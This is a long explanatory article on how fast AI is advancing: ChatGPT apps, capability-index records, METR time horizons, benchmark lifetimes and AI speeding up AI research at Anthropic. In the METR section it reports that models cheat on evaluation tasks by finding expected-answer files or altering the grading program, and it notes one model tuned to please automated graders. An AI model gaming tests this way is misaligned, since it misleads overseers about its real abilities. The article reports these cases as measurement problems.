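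In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model use external tools and data. Connecting five AI assistants to 300 services individually would take up to 1,500 separate connections, but with a shared standard each assistant and service only has to add support once, 305 additions in total. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and by December Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, the programs through which services offer their tools. The count doesn't measure how much people use them.

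OpenAI built its next platform on MCP. On 6 October 2025, it released a preview of a developer kit and opened ChatGPT to apps from seven partners, including Spotify, Canva and Booking.com (OpenAI, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, 2025). It told developers they could reach more than 800 million users. On 17 December, it began accepting apps from other developers (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT*, 2025) and introduced a searchable directory.

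Few people used the apps at first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), based on interviews with app makers, described a "sluggish start" in March 2026, with more than 300 apps available but hard to find. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps* summarises complaints that the apps had brought partners little traffic, that OpenAI was slow to approve them, and that some partners received little data on how people used them. OpenAI acknowledged that developers' experience needed to improve.

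In May an executive at Alpic, a company that builds and distributes such apps, told Modern Retail (2026) that adoption and conversion were "pretty low". He based this on conversations with clients, but he had no commercial reason to play down demand. A developer who posted in *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had about 50 users a day for an app they thought could answer five million ChatGPT queries a week. This is only one developer's guess about one app, but it fits the wider complaint that users could not find what developers had built.

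OpenAI also withdrew Instant Checkout, which had let people buy products from retailers such as Walmart inside ChatGPT. People involved in the programme told Modern Retail that it did not drive sales.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced another attempt at an app ecosystem. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes "plugin extensions", which are full apps inside ChatGPT, with a directory and automatic recommendations during conversations. OpenAI had promised such recommendations a year earlier, and its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* described them as an experiment. The potential audience had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users by the time of OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

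### Which links AI shortened

The next table counts from the day each product reached the public, which was June 2007 for the iPhone and November 2022 for ChatGPT.

| Link in the chain | iPhone | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for outside developers | 8 months (developer kit) | 4 months (plugins) |
| Store or directory | 12 months (App Store) | 13 months (GPT Store), 3 years (app directory) |
| General terms for sharing app revenue | 8 months (70% to developers) | None announced after 46 months |

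OpenAI released developer tools in half the time but was no quicker to open a store. It looks slower if the count starts when developers first got access to GPT-3 through the API, because the GPT Store opened more than three and a half years after that.

AI companies save the most time on hardware and delivery. OpenAI could switch on ChatGPT apps for hundreds of millions of people in one day, without first selling them a new device. Apple's users had to install new software first, and iPod touch owners had to pay $9.95 for it. However, OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom at launch.

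Delivering a product from a server also takes away much of the customer's choice about when to replace it. A person can keep an old phone for years, but someone who uses a model through a chatbot loses it when the company switches it off. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users complained so strongly that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

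OpenAI has found it harder than Apple did to win partners' trust. Apple offered developers the only approved way to put their own programs on the iPhone. Spotify and Booking.com already had websites and phone apps when they joined ChatGPT, so they could lose their direct relationship with customers by putting everything into the chatbot. According to interviews summarised by PYMNTS, some partners have limited what their ChatGPT apps can do to protect that relationship and keep control of payments. Some also found that people hesitated to give an AI assistant their card details. Apple had less of this problem because customers could buy apps through the iTunes accounts they already used for music.

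Developers' revenue is also unsettled. In March 2024 OpenAI began testing payments to a small group of GPT makers in the United States, but RTTNews' *OpenAI Moves ChatGPT Toward An Alternative To The Traditional App Store* (2026) found no general system of billing or revenue sharing in the September announcements. A company with an existing business may accept that for a while because a ChatGPT app can bring it customers, but an independent developer with nothing else to sell has much less reason to build one.

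The apps inside ChatGPT are still new, and better recommendations may bring them more users. OpenAI's developer kit for them turned a year old in October 2026. When Apple's iPhone developer kit was that age, in March 2009, the App Store was a few weeks from its billionth download.

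## Do AI advances arrive in weeks?

The apps inside ChatGPT have grown slowly, but OpenAI and its rivals replace the models that power them several times a year. Whether AI advances arrive in weeks depends on what counts as an advance. An advance could be any new model, a model that beats all earlier ones, or an improvement as large as the one between two well-known generations of models.

### Releases, records and large gains

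Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), calculated from more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Epoch AI's list of scores, as of 1 September 2026, includes nearly 60 models released between January and mid-August of that year. That is about one every four days, but only four of the models set a record.

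GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models led for a median of about seven weeks. Of the 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Leads became much shorter after GPT-4 but have not kept shrinking. By Epoch's dates, the median lead was about seven weeks for those that ended by June 2025, and it has been about the same since. GPT-4's year at the top was unusual, so a comparison that starts there makes the later pace look like a continuing acceleration.

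The table shows the records from March 2025 to June 2026, using Epoch AI's dates and scores.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain on previous record | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
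| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 + 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The row for GPT-5.3 Codex shows 28 + 28 days, a total of 56 days since GPT-5.2 Pro. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Fable 5, a new record came every 44 days and added about 1.8 points, on average.

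Some of these records mean little. GPT-5 Pro gained 0.29 points over GPT-5, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Fable 5's lead is just as doubtful, because Epoch AI scored it slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro in an earlier edition of the index and slightly above it in a later one. Epoch counts any increase as a new leader, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

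Records fall every few weeks, but a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to o1 now takes a little over a year. That gain, of 16.5 points, took 21 months. The record rose by another 15.9 points in the 14 and a half months between o1 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A gain of 17.1 points took just under 10 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, and just under 13 months between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The pace is also uneven. Epoch scored roughly 20 models from mid-June to mid-August 2026, and none beat Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra took the lead from Fable 5 on 3 September, after 86 days, with a score of 167 according to Epoch's page on the model. Someone who followed only that summer's results might have concluded that progress had stalled, and a week later that it had jumped.

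### Releases since October 2026

Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October 2026, and Meta released its Muse Wonder models at about the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. November was busier. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models from four companies in ten days:

| Date | Models | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
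| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

The list overstates the number of separate advances because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The launches also came from rival companies on separate schedules, as in September. Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra almost eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

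Intervals between named generations are longer still. Gemini 3 followed Gemini 2.5 after seven months, according to Storyboard18's *Google unveils Gemini 3 with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2025), and Gemini 4 became available to the public about eleven months later. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and another 13 to reach GPT-6. Companies choose these names, so the intervals reflect marketing as much as research.

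Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming jobs, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

Much of OpenAI's improvement was in price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Several launches in September had also focused on lower prices. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* describes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as offering performance similar to the companies' previous releases for less money. Lower prices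 can matter a great deal to users, but they don't make the best available model more capable.

Rankings can change without a new release. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, revised its index twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra appeared. Fable 5.1 went from 66 points to 57 and then 53, while Astra went from 61 to 55 and then 53, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Fable's five-point lead became a tie, although neither model had changed. The company had added harder tests and dropped one that the best models had nearly mastered.

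### Whether progress has sped up

New records can arrive steadily whether growth is fast or slow, so the size of the gains matters more than their number. Epoch has found that growth sped up in 2024, though its estimates depend on how it divides the data.

Epoch AI first estimated from the data that the pace changed in April 2024. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its later analysis separated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, from other models. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to o1 takes 14 months.

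Both analyses found a faster rate after 2024, but Epoch AI fitted the reasoning models with a straight line, so the yearly gain has stayed about the same since then. Equal gains on the ECI may not be equal gains in everyday ability, because a point has no fixed meaning outside the index. The scale also has no natural zero, so 14 points can't be converted into a percentage.

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic's internal data points to a more recent acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

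METR's result differs from Epoch's straight line partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress did not change.

One company's scores can also rise faster than the overall record when it is catching up with its rivals. At the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was three points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's index. By June 2026, its Fable 5 had the top score. Anthropic's best score had risen 15.6 points in that time, while the highest score from any company had risen 12.5.

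METR itself is cautious about the figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

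METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. This measure has a more intuitive unit than the ECI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.

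Next, METR gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff check the results for cheating. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and find the length at which the chance is 50%. If that length is two hours, the model has a two-hour time horizon. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so the time horizon does not measure how long it can run unattended.

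A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two hours. METR's professionals, whom it compares to new recruits or freelance contractors, take longer on each task than an employee would because they lack the employee's background knowledge. METR also expects horizons to differ widely in other kinds of work, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

### Four doubling times

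Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a curve with a shrinking doubling time. However, estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first set of tasks | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2019 to January 2026, enlarged set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
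| Since 2023, enlarged set, corrected | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7-fold (5 to 11) |
| Since 2024, enlarged set, before correction | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two January 2026 estimates, 196 and 89 days, come from METR (2026), which added longer tasks and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent results. The 129-day figure is from the later fit, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports.

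All four estimates can describe their own data accurately. A fit that starts in 2019 averages the slow early years with the faster recent ones, while a fit that starts in 2024 includes fewer models and depends more on each of them. Epoch AI, using a different method, found that growth in METR's series became 40% faster in October 2024. That increase would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

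The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are currently growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days, and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, but that they can't keep expanding this training so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget.

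### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

That prediction has become hard to test because most of the tasks are too short to measure the best models. METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Even in the enlarged set, only 5 of 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

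METR's central estimate for that model is 17.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 129 days, task length grows by only 30% in seven weeks, the median time between ECI records. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect an improvement of that size.

The other difficulty is that models may cheat, for example by finding the file with the expected answers or altering the program that marks their work. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Metavert reports that METR considers none of these a robust measurement. In an earlier review, METR judged that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

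New tests may make it possible to measure longer tasks again. Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, in which a model works for up to weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model scored 56% soon after its launch. To extend the old series with MirrorCode results, METR would still need to know how long people take to do the same work.

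### Moore's law and other technologies

Even by the slower estimates, time horizons are growing faster than Moore's law. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to every two years. A quantity that doubles every 129 days grows about 50-fold in two years.

Moore's law is itself exceptional. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee estimated yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technologies in *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021). They inferred each rate from how central the technology's patents are in the patent citation network, rather than measuring its performance directly. Researchers had tested this method on about 30 technologies with known rates.

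Their estimates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical skin treatments such as hair removal, to 228.8% for a type of network software. More than four-fifths of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year. At 25%, performance doubles in about three years. At 1.9% it takes almost 37 years, and at 228.8% it takes between three and a half and seven months, depending on how the rate compounds. The growth in AI's time horizons is therefore close to the top of this range, but not clearly beyond it.

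The comparison has limits because task length, unlike transistor count, is not a count of physical parts. A two-hour task is not necessarily twice as hard as a one-hour task, and a model that can complete it may not be twice as useful. Horizons also started from a very low base. An increase from four seconds to eight counts as one doubling, just like an increase from four hours to eight.

Moore's original observation was also about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, whereas METR does not hold the cost of running a model constant. Chips kept improving at roughly the rate Moore described for decades, while METR's data cover about seven years.

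### How long hard tests last

Another measure of the speed of progress is how long a test stays difficult. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers have repeatedly written benchmarks that they expected to challenge AI for years, but models mastered them soon after publication.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10%. By June, Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. Epoch had corrected the problems in June, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable, but errors in the problems cannot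 account for a change of that size.

The ARC Prize Foundation writes puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that are hard for AI. Models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in March 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% eleven months later. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced static puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September.

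The foundation tested Astra again the same day, using software features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its memory, and it scored 99.9%. The foundation treats 63% as the fair figure for comparison with other models. ARC-AGI-3 is still a useful test by that figure, but if the 99.9% score counts, it was useful for less than six months.

Short lifetimes do not by themselves show that progress is accelerating. Suppose that a model's score on a benchmark is

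s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

where a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and k is larger when the problems are more alike. To go from 5% to 95%, ability has to rise by about 5.9/k. If it rises by r a year, the benchmark lasts 5.9/(kr) years from the first few correct answers to near mastery. The difficulty, d, does not appear in that result. A harder benchmark stays near zero for longer, but once models begin to solve it, they finish it no more slowly. Its scores can also leap within months if its problems are all about equally hard, even while ability rises at a constant rate.

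### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks their customers read about and can train a model on similar problems, so a rising score may reflect preparation for the test more than general ability. Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra give this objection some support. The model did well on many benchmarks, but Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback from users. He finds it very good at producing output that automated graders score highly, but poor at working out what a person wanted.

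Testers can make it harder for developers to train for a benchmark by keeping its problems secret. Artificial Analysis increased the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 45% during its September revisions, according to TRT Haber. Scores fell, but the company also added harder tests, so it is unclear how much of the earlier results came from preparation. Combining many benchmarks in one index also offers some protection. The ECI includes 50 or more, so a developer gains little by training for one of them.

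The objection is also weaker against growth rates than against individual scores. If preparation had always added five points to every model's ECI, the scores would be too high but the yearly gain would be the same. To produce a false acceleration, developers would have had to keep increasing their preparation. That is possible, particularly since 2024, when reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a larger part of training. Benchmarks favour such problems, so the measured acceleration may be real in programming and mathematics and smaller in work that is harder to mark.

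### Success half the time

METR's best-known time horizons use a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a person, but METR also publishes horizons for 80%. The table gives both for models released between November 2025 and April 2026, as reported by Metavert.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
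| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The models rank differently under the stricter 80% standard. Opus 4.6's horizon is almost twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50%, but shorter at 80%. GPT-5.4 has a shorter horizon than GPT-5.2 on both measures, though it came out three months later and scores higher on the ECI. Neither difference is certain, because the confidence intervals are wide.

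A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on the model for the first group if they knew in advance which tasks were in it, but would otherwise have to check all its work.

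Errors also accumulate when a job has many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and it doesn't correct them.

The 80% horizons in the table are about a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones. METR says the two have followed very similar trends, so a higher standard of reliability mainly delays when a model can handle a task of a given length. With a doubling time of 129 days, a fourfold gap means a delay of about eight and a half months, and a tenfold gap about fourteen. The delay would be longer for work that needs 99% reliability, but METR cannot yet measure how much longer, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

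## When AI helps to build the next AI

A model that fails at half of its longer tasks can still help the people who build its successor, because they can run the code it writes and keep what works. AI companies now use their models this way on a large scale, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this practice. If a model helps its makers build a better one sooner, and the better one helps them more, AI development speeds itself up, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

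The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't require a program to rewrite its own code. Researchers, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can together form a feedback loop, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. Heavier use of AI in research doesn't by itself show that the gains are adding to that capacity.

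### One development cycle

To build a new model, a company comes up with ideas, writes the code for them, tries them out in small experiments, trains the full model, tests it and releases it. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

AI has changed coding more than any other part of AI development. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, and AI may write longer programs than a person would. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if each line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

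The evidence on AI's research ideas is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found models weak both at choosing what to try and at carrying it out. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so half the time.

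AI agents can set up experiments and analyse the results, but the experiments run on expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Agents do best when a computer can score the result. In developers' tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, but the models solved few of the complex debugging problems.

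Training the full model takes a long time no matter how quickly the company wrote the code. AI can improve the software that runs on the chips, but if the chips already do useful work half the time, better software can at most double their output. Testing is partly automatic, though people still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

A company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A law that applies only at release would not cover such a model until after it had helped to build the next one.

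### Why a much faster step may do little for the whole

Suppose AI makes a share a of the cycle run s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The accelerated part now takes a/s of the old total and the rest still takes 1 − a, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show the limits of parallel computing. If AI makes 60% of the cycle five times as fast, that part shrinks to 12% of the old total. The whole cycle then takes 52% as long as before, so it runs 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the other 40% would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

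| Share of the cycle accelerated | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 20 |

If a company has already used AI to make 60% of its work five times as fast, the other 40% now takes up 77% of the shortened cycle. The company therefore gains little by speeding up the same work further, and gains more by extending AI to the other steps.

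The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the company does the same work as before. In practice, projects overlap, and a team that can produce code with little effort can try ideas it would once have dropped, or design experiments that need fewer chips. A shorter cycle also doesn't guarantee faster progress, because a company that releases models twice as often, each with half the usual improvement, progresses at the same rate as before.

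### The feedback condition

The bottleneck formula describes how much one AI model helps researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much more the next one helps. To study this, Cunningham and colleagues adapt Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, training a model to match GPT-2 took about 1/700 as much computation in 2026 as in 2019. Better AI helps researchers find further improvements, but they tend to find the easy ones first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. In industries from farming to semiconductors, improvements have become so much harder to find that steady progress has required ever more research.

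Progress accelerates on its own if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The second term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, c, is the number of points gained per unit of proportional growth in efficiency, so a 1% gain adds c/100 points.

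Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, which means that a 1% improvement in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 0.065 points raise it by about 1%, which improves efficiency by another 1%. The second improvement is then as large as the first. If each improvement instead leads to a larger one, progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, progress slows down unless the company keeps adding researchers or chips.

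The threshold for e is therefore about 15% per point, and the true figure is estimated to have been around 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, while 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

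The authors think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. The authors do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also estimate a much smaller shortfall than Naam, who estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger.

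The value of r is uncertain too. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year because companies run so many AI agents. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, r has fallen below 1 and the threshold for e is higher than 15%.

### The compute bottleneck

A company may have far more ideas than it can test. If AI helps researchers produce ten times as many proposals while the number of chips stays the same, they can choose better experiments but cannot run ten times as many. How much this matters depends on how easily good judgement can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from past prices and spending was inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, although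 this would be expensive.

The size of training runs may also limit progress. One study found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only as training runs get larger, and a company that stopped adding chips would soon gain little from better algorithms. Alternatively, researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because companies kept building larger ones. With fewer chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

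AI may also improve only some parts of the training process. If two parts each use half of the computation and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency can at most double, as in the bottleneck formula. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI cannot improve limit it.

Companies can loosen these limits by earning more and buying more chips, which adds a slower feedback loop through the economy. That loop depends on people outside the companies. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

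### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only a company's public models and its own statements about its research. Anthropic gave METR's staff internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

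METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The best-known evidence for this estimate is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

That number depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

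The choice of starting point can matter even more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's estimates from the time of Claude Mythos Preview. In these estimates, growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change in pace began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2.

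It is harder to show that AI is causing the acceleration than to show that progress has accelerated, because a new training method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which came from a change in how developers train models. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on METR's assessment and has not seen the redacted material.

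According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes would show rivals how to go faster. He has a point, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

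The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually a checkable result. METR is less sure about broader work, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of its text, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Cunningham and colleagues argue that progress on the two could differ because an AI system needs only narrow skills, such as optimising code, to speed up AI research. Those skills could improve quickly while the ability to do most other jobs does not. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and Anthropic's index has at times understated how much more its models could do in real use.

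METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. This is directly relevant to the compute objection, but METR says it is not confident in the conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### What the companies measure

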